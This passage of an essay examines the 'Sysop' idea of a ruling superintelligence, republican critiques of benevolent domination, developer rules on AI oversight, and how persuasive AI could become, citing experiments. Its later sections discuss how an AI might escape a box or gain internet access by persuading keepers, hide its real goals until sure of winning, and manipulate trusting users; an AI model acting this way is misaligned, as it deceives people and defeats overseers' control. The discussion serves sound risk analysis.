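In August 2001, Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, an old political idea in a new science-fiction setting. He doubted that any such ruler could keep up with the information it needed. He also objected to the claim that the only alternative to a Sysop was death, writing that people who make it treat the question as settled and discourage others from looking for different answers.

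Sandberg's alternative was a society that never settles down. Disasters would happen, and people would develop countermeasures as they went along. If people spread out and remained free to experiment, some of them might survive a threat that a Sysop had missed. He admitted that this picture was messy and hard to analyse, which put it at a disadvantage against a solution that can be stated in one sentence.

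Atkins said he was eager to find a better theoretical solution than the Sysop but didn't accept gambling as one. He worried that a single hostile superintelligence could kill everybody. Sandberg's society can learn from a disaster only if some people survive it, and nobody knows where that limit lies. Within it, Sandberg's approach has a real advantage, because the people who suffer from a mistake can respond to it without first convincing a guardian that it is one.

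Bone raised a different difficulty in December 2001, during the debate over how security measures after the 11 September attacks were affecting civil liberties. Atkins had written that a Sysop was meant to create "the most perfect universe possible". Bone replied that people might never agree on what that meant, because safety always trades off against liberty. His point also applies to self-correction. If a Sysop prevented every climbing accident by talking climbers out of dangerous routes, a doctor might consider that a success while a climber considered it a failure. The Sysop would have to decide which of them was right before it could correct the mistake.

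### Whether absolute enforcement is like a law of physics

Eugen Leitl, who had distinguished between stopping someone from acting and changing his mind, objected in June 2002 to absolute enforcement itself more than to any particular rules. Whoever the local deity might be, he wrote, "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky asked him whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil.

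Yudkowsky also compared two ways of stopping someone from shooting him. Society threatens the gunman with life in prison, while a Sysop would give the gunman an error message. He thought the only differences were that the error message works better and involves no retribution. Similarly, if it is right for society to outlaw slavery, he couldn't see why it would be wrong to make slavery impossible. He added that society and physics already left him with far fewer choices than he would have inside a Friendly singleton.

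The comparison with physics holds in several ways. Being unable to walk through a wall doesn't humiliate anyone. If nobody can break a rule, nobody has to be punished for breaking it, and a rich offender can't escape punishment by hiring a better lawyer. A woman whose violent ex-husband is physically unable to touch her is safer, and in an ordinary sense freer, than one who has to hope hers will obey a court order.

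But a Sysop, unlike gravity, would make decisions, and people can reasonably demand that it justify them. In December 2001 Bradbury contrasted a world in which everyone develops as fast as they choose with one in which "overlords" have to grant them favours. Yudkowsky answered that this assumed the overlord would sometimes refuse, and asked when a law of physics had last decided to interfere with a falling rock. A Sysop, however, would have to decide whether to allow Bradbury's conscious girlfriend, and it could decide differently next year.

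Physical laws also don't change in response to people's plans. Engineers learned to build aircraft because gravity stayed the same while they worked on the problem. They would have failed if gravity had changed to defeat every design. A Sysop that has to stay ahead of every possible conspiracy would adapt in roughly this way, studying designs for escaping its control and blocking them.

Finally, a rule that somebody enforces can be unjust, unlike a law of physics. Before the American Civil War, federal law required people to return escaped slaves to their owners, but thousands of slaves reached freedom because enforcement was poor. So although Yudkowsky's example of slavery supports enforcing a good rule absolutely, it also shows how terrible it would be to enforce a bad one as reliably.

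Suppose a society has 100 rules, of which five are mistakes, and people repeal each mistaken rule after 20 years. The five mistakes add up to 100 years of bad rules. A system that is better at ethics might recognise four of them at once. But if it never recognises the fifth, and nobody can overrule it, that rule will still be doing harm after 1,000 years. People also sometimes repeal good rules, which the system might prevent. Even so, a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do can cause more harm if its mistakes are permanent.

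Leitl made the related complaint that enforcing a fixed consensus would lead to stagnation. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would learn how people form and improve their moral opinions, rather than a fixed set of those opinions. He expected such an AI to read Leitl's message someday, and said that if Leitl had a good argument that absolute enforcement was evil, the AI should be able to recognize its strength at least as well as other people could.

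This replaces citizens' right to overrule with a right to be heard. They would get a more patient hearing than most people get from their governments, but its value would depend on the AI's judgment. In human politics, people can often get a bad law changed by voting out the officials who like it, without having to convince them.

By then Yudkowsky had largely stopped defending the scenario in public. In December 2001 he had told Bradbury to "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked" because he could not explain it to a substantial minority of people. He still attributed their distrust to instinct and had not accepted that they were right. Political philosophers have a reason for the distrust that does not depend on instinct.

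### The kindly master

Suppose a slave has a kind, lazy master who never interferes with him and lets him live where he likes, marry whom he likes and keep his wages. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this slave is not free, because he can do these things only as long as his master feels like letting him. The slave would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A slave with a kindly master is therefore still unfree, and Pettit compares him to a horse whose rider has let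 the reins go slack.

Domination and interference can therefore each occur without the other. The kindly master dominates without interfering. A tax inspector interferes with people but does not dominate them if they can challenge her decision and voters can change the law she applies. Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test": people who are free in this sense can look each other in the eye without needing to flatter or fear each other.

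In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applied this account to superintelligence. He began with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow saw much of the later work on Friendly AI as an attempt to make sure that people are lucky, but he argued that the pets of kind owners are still pets.

Sparrow argued that a Friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it. He then considered an AI that acts as a civil servant, asking people what they want and carrying it out. He thought this was better but not enough, because a government must listen to its citizens, and they must also be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced. Their ultimate check is the power to overthrow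 it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt, which is why they worry so much about making it friendly.

Sparrow's hardest case is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He conceded that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but still thought the AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against humanity's interests. He doubted that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that an AI with them would count as a real agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI's idea of people's interests was slightly wrong.

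He expected domination to affect how people behave. Just as dogs work to please their owners, people might try to please the AI in case it turned against them, and they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This prediction could be wrong, because people who had lived safely under a Sysop for 300 years might never think about it turning against them. On Pettit's account they would still be unfree, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he feels relaxed.

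Sparrow's argument explains why the Standing Challenge left so many critics unsatisfied. By excluding "having nanobots fully under my control", Yudkowsky excluded what republicans mean by freedom. A dominated person's complaint is that someone else decides which acts are forbidden, even if she has no complaint about any particular prohibition. Sparrow concluded that people who take superintelligence seriously have a strong reason to stop research that might lead to it, though he allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should accept being its pets.

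### Replies to Sparrow

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replied that if people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, as Sparrow argues, they should not want God to exist either. God would have even more power, nobody could overthrow him, and his goodness would not prevent domination any more than the AI's friendliness does. Luck argued that each of Sparrow's points also applies to God, so anyone who hopes that there is a God has to give up one of Sparrow's premises.

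Luck rejected the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagined a distant future in which humanity, now rich, decadent and frightened, decides to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or may soon have it. An AI that can't act against humanity's interests would let the attack happen, while one that can would stop it. Luck thought the second AI was better, even though it dominates people. He concluded that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

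The story shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. But most tyrants also claim to act for the right reasons, and people under a superintelligence would have no independent way to check whether such a claim was true. Luck himself was not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. He also cited the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children because children could not otherwise receive intimate and adequate care. He did not claim that adults are like children, and the comparison is also limited because children grow up and courts can intervene against parents in the meantime.

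Building a Sysop also differs from hoping that God exists, because the Sysop's makers would impose a master on six billion people who had not asked for one. If God exists, no human imposed him on the rest.

Sparrow's argument also depends on whether the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination. Any five of your neighbours could overpower you if they agreed to. If that ability is enough, everyone is already dominated all the time, and a Sysop would not be taking away a freedom people now have. A republican can answer that your neighbours would have to coordinate and would then face the police, whereas a Sysop would need no help and no one could hold it to account. That is a good answer, but it makes domination depend on how easily and safely someone could interfere, so domination comes in degrees, as Pettit accepts.

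If domination comes in degrees, a Sysop might reduce the total. Sparrow observes that many women and many employees already know what it is like to live at someone else's whim. A Sysop could end much of that by making violence impossible and giving everyone enough to live on. Someone who now lives under a warlord might gladly live under a remote and well-behaved machine instead. However, outsiders may sometimes come to help people against a warlord, or to help me against my neighbours.

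 Nobody could come to help against a Sysop.

Another reply is that an agent can be incapable of wanting certain things. Luck pointed out that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Yudkowsky likewise thought that an AI's motives could be as solid a safeguard as a physical impossibility. If he was right, an AI could be a real agent and still be unable to turn on people, which would remove one of Sparrow's doubts. But unless people could verify a particular AI's motives, they would have to live with it as if it might change.

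### Yudkowsky's later doubts

*Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) raises a problem with living under a benevolent superintelligence that would remain even if the AI never abused its power. It discusses the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and cities. The human citizens are healthy, rich and mostly happy, and if they want something, they ask a Mind.

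He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help defeat the White Witch, but Aslan could have done it without them. The Minds likewise do not need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would want new superintelligent beings around them if they could have the same health, wealth and prospects without any. He preferred to let existing people remain the main characters and grow more intelligent at their own pace.

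He still wanted a superintelligence, but he wanted the first one to have no conscious experience, if possible, so that it would not be a new kind of person that had already displaced humanity. He thought creating such a person was too large and too permanent a decision for him to make on everyone's behalf.

One reader objected that this only delays the problem, because among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind as fast as possible and will then overshadow everyone else. Even one person in a million would be 6,000 people. Holding them back for the sake of the others would restrict people who had harmed nobody, which is hard to reconcile with the volition standard of 2001.

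*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) explores further how help can weaken people. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants him to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 and gives him the missing $250. On one view, he earned 99.975% of the money himself. On another, his work made no difference, because the AI would have given him the whole million if he had done nothing. An AI that gave him a million dollars and left would have helped him more but controlled his future less.

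| Own earnings | Total if the AI tops them up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives $1 million regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If an AI tops up a person's income to a million dollars, every dollar the person earns below a million reduces the AI's gift by a dollar, whereas with a flat gift, every dollar earned is an extra dollar. Yudkowsky described a desire not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent", and argued that a Friendly AI should respect it.

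The essay's remedy was a world with better rules that people can understand and that do not change. The idea came from courts, which follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the law and plan their lives. Likewise, people know that gravity does not adapt to individuals, so they learn how it works and use it instead of praying for it to spare their aeroplanes.

In December 2001, he had asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a rule came from a Sysop or from physics. He now saw a difference that he thought a good designer should care about. The Sysop of 2001 often fails by that standard. To judge Bradbury's case, for example, it would have to examine how one woman came to consent, and no citizen could work out the answer from a published rule.

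One reader pointed out that the rules people want may be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. The reply in the comments was that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict their decisions because they think in similar ways. That would help if the superintelligence reasoned like a human judge, but not where it understood more than people do. Citizens would therefore find it harder to plan around a Sysop the more it relied on its superior judgment.

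### Hibbard's demand for public control

The essays of 2008 and 2009 still left the design of the superintelligence to whoever built it. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had argued for years that the public should decide. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by ignoring politics.

He expected individual researchers to have the important ideas but not to control the results. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not five thousand, and the companies and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a broad public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor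 AI development.

Hibbard also thought the Institute's guidelines were too vague to restrain such organisations. They did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself. He added that the AI could work out the final meaning of Friendliness only once it was superintelligent, so until then somebody else would have to choose the values that guided its learning.

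The Institute held that regulation would not work and was not needed. In the passages Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. In his June 2002 exchange with Leitl, he added that attempts to slow AI down would slow non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The Institute later asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

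Yudkowsky's warning about who would slow down first is a serious objection to badly designed rules, especially rules that apply in only one country. His confidence in the brightest researchers is less persuasive, because being able to give an AI the right goals doesn't give them permission to do it. Hibbard was right about the importance of money, since companies with enormous data centres now build the most capable models.

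In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute, if it rejected government regulation, intended its own AI to take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, Hibbard asked, how would it make anyone else use a friendly design? The argument for a Sysop comes close to accepting the first possibility, except that the AI rather than the Institute would decide whether to take over.

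The kind of regulation Hibbard wanted would give the public a say in a superintelligence's initial goals. It would not by itself let the public correct the system later, because neither a government agency nor the programmers could overrule a finished Sysop. To keep the ability to correct it, regulators would have to refuse to approve any system they could not stop.

### What developers now ask of their models

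Two leading AI companies have since published documents about how their models should behave, and both companies ask for something quite different from a Transition Guide. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority, during the current period of AI development, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may disagree with its overseers and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. Anthropic also forbids Claude from helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks.

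OpenAI's Model Spec is more formal, with a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority. The versions from late 2025 tell OpenAI's models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

Yudkowsky wanted the Guide to decide whether to take power, because he thought a good enough mind would decide better than its programmers. Anthropic hopes Claude will have good values too, but it does not want Claude to act on them by escaping human control, even when that would be right. Its main reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to make such exceptions safe. A model with subtly wrong values might be just as confident as one with good values.

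The documents also differ from the Sysop Scenario in whose behaviour the rules restrict. A Sysop makes sure that nobody commits murder, while Anthropic's absolute prohibitions apply to Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it has no duty to prevent such attacks by every available means. A rule that restricts only an AI's own actions gives it no reason to monitor everybody or to gather the power that prevention would need.

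These rules leave the power to correct the models mainly with the companies. A republican would ask, as Hibbard did, who can correct the companies. Courts, legislators and customers can to some extent, but the documents are weak protection because the companies can rewrite them. A model may also fail to follow them.

Anthropic considers giving AIs irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step than giving them more freedom to act, and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. A Sysop would have such power from the start.

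## What superhuman persuasion means and whether it has a ceiling

Unlike a Sysop, which people would be unable to overrule, a sufficiently persuasive AI would leave them unwilling to do so. Writers on the subject often conflate several claims about how persuasive a machine could become, some much stronger than others.

### Four claims about persuasion

An AI that raises money for charity can illustrate all four.

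| Claim | What the AI fundraiser would have to do |
|---|---|
| Above average | Raise more per conversation than an ordinary volunteer |
| Above the best | Raise more than the best human fundraiser could from the same people |
| Broad persuasion | Given a few months, turn most people into supporters or opponents of the charity, whichever it chose |
| Near-total control | Get almost any stranger to sign over her house in a ten-minute chat |

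Strictly speaking, an AI has superhuman persuasion once it persuades better than the best human, but the margin might be small. Suppose a charity approaches 1,000 households, of which 60 would give something if they heard the right appeal, and the best human fundraiser gets money from 50. A perfect persuader would get money from all 60, and the other 940 would still give nothing. So outperforming every human fundraiser would be only weak evidence that an AI was close to broad persuasion.

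Whether an AI counts as superhuman also depends on who counts as the best human persuader. A professional may be the best at persuading strangers, but a man's wife may have more influence over him than any professional does. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than every professional and still have less influence over him than his wife.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, proposes a test that falls somewhere between beating the best human and broad persuasion. A person is told that she will be talking to an AI that can make realistic fake videos and may be lying to her. She then talks to it for as long as she likes. The AI passes if there is an even chance that, for the next few days, she would rather get her information from it than from anyone else.

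This test involves only one conclusion, that the AI is worth trusting, but someone who accepts it will probably believe the AI about other things too. Her trust need not be permanent. If it lasts three days and she talks to the AI every morning, the AI has several chances to renew it before it fades.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and filtering

Suppose that Omar's town is about to vote on a flood barrier, and that his AI assistant is trying to get him to vote yes. It could do this in several ways:

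- **Rational persuasion:** It shows him a century of river levels and an honest estimate of the cost, and he votes yes because of them.
- **Manipulation:** It waits until a storm is keeping him awake, then asks him to picture his daughter's bedroom under water.
- **Deception:** It tells him that his street flooded in 1962, which is false.
- **Control of what he sees:** It summarises the local news for him each morning and leaves out the reports that the barrier is over budget. Every sentence he reads is true.

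In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Persuasion is rational if the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving them reasons, the person changes it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Since many people doubt that an AI can intend anything, McKenna treats the company or government that uses the AI as the persuader. That fits a political campaign's chatbot, but it fits less well when an AI chooses its own messages to serve its own goals.

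Omar might also vote yes just because his assistant recommends it. McKenna gives the similar case of someone who adopts a political commentator's opinion without hearing any argument for it. By McKenna's definition, the commentator has influenced this person but hasn't persuaded him. Deferring to others isn't wrong in itself, since people defer to doctors and engineers all the time, but it means an AI could have a great deal of influence without being good at arguing.

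Broad persuasion can't consist entirely of rational persuasion. Either the barrier is worth its cost or it isn't, and the evidence as a whole can't favour both answers. An assistant that could bring Omar to either answer would, at least sometimes, have to mislead him, play on his weaknesses or hide some evidence. An AI that argued honestly and left nothing out would have a ceiling set by the facts. It might be extremely convincing when right but would have little success when wrong. The dispute about a ceiling is therefore mostly about the less honest methods.

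### The text-only terminal

Yudkowsky made the best-known early claim about superhuman persuasion in 2002. Some people wanted to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter how secure the hardware is, because "Humans are not secure" and the AI would make its keeper want to release it. He believed that a "transhuman" mind, one that thinks faster and better than a human, "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", though he added "probably" in another version of the sentence on the same page.

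To escape sealed hardware, an AI needs to persuade only one person to make one decision. To take over her mind, it would have to get her to do many other things, including things she would normally refuse. Someone who talks a bank clerk into opening the safe has not taken over the clerk's mind. Yudkowsky's argument against sealed hardware requires only that an AI could persuade someone to let it out, but the sentence people remember describes taking over a mind, which is close to total control.

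Yudkowsky also played the AI in two private online tests that year, with volunteers as the keepers, and kept the conversations secret. These tests prove little, and he himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell what changed a keeper's mind or whether it would work on anyone else. The two volunteers came from Yudkowsky's own circle, so they don't represent people in general, and neither was guarding a real machine that might do harm. At most, a keeper who gave in would show that people who are certain nobody could persuade them can be wrong.

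### Social manipulation as a superpower

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six "superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted.

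Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. By this standard, a super-persuader would have to outdo all the world's advertisers, preachers, politicians and parents together.

This standard measures total influence, whereas the four claims are about how well an AI persuades the people it talks to. Suppose a good human persuader has ten conversations a day and changes one mind in 20, or one every two days. An AI with the same success rate that held ten million conversations a day would change half a million minds daily. It might begin to approach Bostrom's standard without being more persuasive than the best humans in any single conversation. Conversely, an AI that could make one person do almost anything, but could reach only that person, would have little influence until it used that person to reach others.

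Bostrom thought that an AI with one of these abilities might acquire the rest. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't control them. This objection is a reason not to assume that intelligence automatically makes an agent persuasive. But unlike an elephant with a mouse, an AI that had learned from human writing could at least talk to the people it wanted to influence.

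### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Human persuaders vary widely in skill, and a few have been persuasive enough to found religions. Some are good at sensing what worries a listener, and others at explaining things clearly. An AI might combine these strengths and never get tired or lose its temper. *Risks from AI persuasion* treats what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given a lot of time with a person and a lot of information about her, as a lower bound on what is possible. It would be an odd coincidence if the best human persuader so far had already reached the ceiling.

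This is a good reason to expect that an AI could surpass the best human persuaders, but a weaker reason to expect broad persuasion, because famous persuaders may owe much of their success to circumstances. If 1,024 equally gifted politicians each fought ten elections that were no better than coin tosses, on average one would win all ten, and her biographers would credit her skill. Some persuasive strengths also depend on who is speaking. A speech may move an audience because the speaker went to prison for her beliefs, and it would lose most of its force if a machine gave it.

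An AI could also learn from far more conversations than any human. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who are paid $20 an hour and report their opinions afterwards. A person who had ten such chats every working day for 40 years would have about 100,000.

That much practice would reveal differences too small for a human to notice. Suppose one version of an appeal works on 5% of people and another on 5.5%. Telling them apart reliably takes roughly 30,000 conversations with each. Someone having 2,500 conversations a year would need 24 years for this one comparison, while an AI could make hundreds of such comparisons with its 30 million chats. Each improvement would be small, but a persuader that found many of them could end up well ahead of people who rely on experience and instinct.

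The AI would learn fastest about effects that show up at once. People may say they agree to be polite or to end the conversation, and finding out whether they act differently a month later takes much longer. So the argument that practice would make an AI superhuman at persuasion is strongest for things like sales and donations, where it could well surpass the best human persuaders. The argument is much weaker for rare decisions, such as a president deciding whether to hand over an army, because the AI would have too few cases to practise on.

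Finally, an AI might build a model of its listener from what she has written and said, and test thousands of approaches on it before speaking to her. The model would not have to be perfect. If it predicted each reply correctly 90% of the time, it would get all 20 replies in a conversation right only about 12% of the time, but the AI could revise its plan after each one. The technique would help more in a long relationship than in a single short exchange, so it supports broad persuasion better than near-total control.

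Even a perfect model of a person would not guarantee that she could be persuaded. A perfect model of a committed vegetarian might show that nothing anyone could say tonight would get her to eat a steak. To defend near-total control, someone would have to argue that almost anyone can be quickly persuaded to do almost anything, and neither practice nor modelling gives any reason to believe that.

There is some evidence that human brains can hold extreme beliefs. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions people with brain damage or neurological conditions who are convinced that impostors have replaced their families, or that they themselves don't exist. No amount of contrary evidence changes their minds. But injuries, illnesses and drugs cause these beliefs, whereas the AI in the box can use only words. The beliefs also tend to be of a few typical kinds, and giving someone a chosen belief seems much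 harder. These cases are therefore weak evidence for the claim of near-total control.

### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the idea of near-total control through words is absurd. In a 2023 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself".

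Words act through what a listener believes and cares about, so very probably no sentence will get people to do just anything. This is a good reason to reject the idea that persuasion could give near-total control. But "Your house is on fire and your children are inside" can make a parent run into a burning building, because the parent believes it and already loves the children. A liar who knows what a listener loves could still have a lot of influence.

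Caplan also chose an act that most people resist more than almost any other, and allowed the persuader only a few seconds to talk. His example therefore has little bearing on broad persuasion, which could take months and change a person's beliefs one at a time. It is also irrelevant to whether an AI could persuade better than the best humans, because no human can do what he describes either.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt. He and his colleagues argue that people are "epistemically vigilant", meaning they watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. McKenna draws on this work to explain why advertising and propaganda usually have small effects. He grants that people fall for tricks but thinks there may be limits to how persuadable they are, in which case no future technology would make AI much more persuasive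 than humans.

Vigilance is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could persuade most people of most conclusions while they regard it as a stranger. It is less of an obstacle to a source that has earned their trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant that gives its user correct and relevant information about everyday matters, where she can check the answers. She comes to rely on it for answers she can't check, and eventually lets it choose and summarise her news.

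An AI assistant could mislead someone who isn't gullible, since a careful person should give more trust to a source with a good record. If the assistant earned that trust and then slanted one answer in a hundred, only on questions she could not check, she would be unlikely ever to find out. Vigilance therefore limits what an AI can achieve in one conversation much more than what it can achieve over several years. A person would be better protected if she sometimes got her news elsewhere.

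Evolution gives another reason to expect a low ceiling. Among our ancestors, gullible people would have lost food and mates to skilled persuaders. If selection has favored both persuading and resisting persuasion for a very long time, few easy tricks that work on everybody should be left. Long division didn't help our ancestors survive, so arithmetic wasn't under the same selection, and a calculator easily beats every human at arithmetic. On this view, AIs should find it harder to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics.

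The argument is most convincing against near-total control in a short exchange, because a person whom a stranger could talk into anything in ten minutes would have been in constant danger. The CIA had little success finding methods of mind control in its MKUltra programme, but this supports the argument only slightly because the programme seems to have been badly run.

Natural selection protects animals only against dangers that their ancestors faced. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball is fairly safe from a fox but not from a car. Human defences against persuasion evolved against other humans, who could not practise on millions of strangers or remember everything a listener had ever told them. These defences might fail against an AI if there are methods of persuasion that no human has been able to use. Nobody knows whether such methods exist, so our evolved defences are a reason to expect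 slow progress in persuasion but not a firm limit on it.

People might also have AIs on their own side. Omar could ask a second assistant to check what the first one tells him about the barrier. Such rivalry would limit broad persuasion, because an AI could not bring people to any conclusion it liked if an equally good one were arguing for the opposite. Either AI could still be above the best, just as two evenly matched lawyers may both be better than any other lawyer in the country.

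This protection works only if a rival disagrees and people listen to it. If the first superintelligence had the decisive lead that Yudkowsky expected, it would have no equal to argue with. Even many equally capable AIs might disagree about flood barriers but all agree that people should give AIs more freedom. Someone who hears about the world through a single assistant might also never find out what the others were saying.

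### How much persuasion a takeover would need

An AI that wanted to take irreversible control of the world would need certain people to do certain things, such as leaving it switched on or giving it access to more computers. It would not need anyone's complete obedience, and people might be inclined to do many of these things anyway.

Caplan (2016) agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI with bad goals would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and to hide its real thoughts until it was almost certain of winning. But he doubted that AIs would gain capability quickly enough to make this a pressing danger. The programmers would not be hard to persuade, because they would have spent years trying to build a friendly AI and would be hoping to hear that they had succeeded.

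In the 2023 interview, Caplan also said he trusted the off switch, because people have nearly always built machines that somebody can shut down. To defeat this safeguard, an AI would only have to persuade whoever controls the switch to wait another week, which is far easier than the task in his ten-word example.

The AI's chances would also depend on how many people had to agree. Suppose 20 engineers have the authority to approve its internet access, and it has a 10% chance of persuading any one of them. If only one has to approve, the AI has an 88% chance of getting access. If two have to approve, its chance is 61%, and if five have to, about 4%.

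These figures hold only if the AI can approach all 20 engineers and each decides independently. But the first engineer to refuse might warn the others, or the first to agree might help convince them. The AI might also do better by targeting the engineer who trusts it most.

Not every takeover would depend on skill at persuasion. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Caplan, he raised an argument from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Karnofsky holds that AIs no more capable than smart humans could still overwhelm people by numbers, because software can copy itself far faster than people can raise and educate children. Caplan replied that he was not worried as long as the machines served the purposes humans had given them. On this route to a takeover, above-average persuasion might be more than enough, and the main dispute is about the AIs' goals.

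McKenna likewise worries mainly about quantity. He fears that a few powerful companies or governments could dominate the arguments people hear, even if AI never becomes much more persuasive than humans.

Governing people by persuasion after a takeover would be harder than using persuasion to bring one about. An AI that needed approval from just one of 20 engineers could look for the most trusting one, but to keep control of a whole society with words, it would have to keep most people convinced year after year and deal with those who were hardest to convince. That would take something close to broad persuasion, unless the AI also chose what people read or, like a Sysop, could physically stop them from acting against it.

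## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers can measure how far existing chatbots change people's minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. The effect was still there two months later. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

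Most of the early work looked only at persuasion towards the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion towards both truth and falsehood with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who pushed the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders were paid for succeeding.

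| Partner | Correct answers when the partner pushed the right one | Correct answers when the partner pushed the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human partners did when it was truthful, and did about twice as much harm as they did when it was not. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human, but this gap shrank by about a point with each further question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, the share who followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Those who confidently rejected a human partner's false argument kept trusting that partner as much as before.

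This is some evidence for the vigilance that Mercier describes, at least when people know enough to catch a lie. Persuasiveness also depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the earlier human persuaders, although it was better at deceiving people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI matched or beat human persuaders in some experiments and did worse in others, and that much of the variation was due to context.

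Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that these brief chats moved people towards whichever candidate they had liked less. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign. The chats had an effect despite this knowledge, but the participants had also agreed to listen to the AI.

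### What makes a chatbot persuasive

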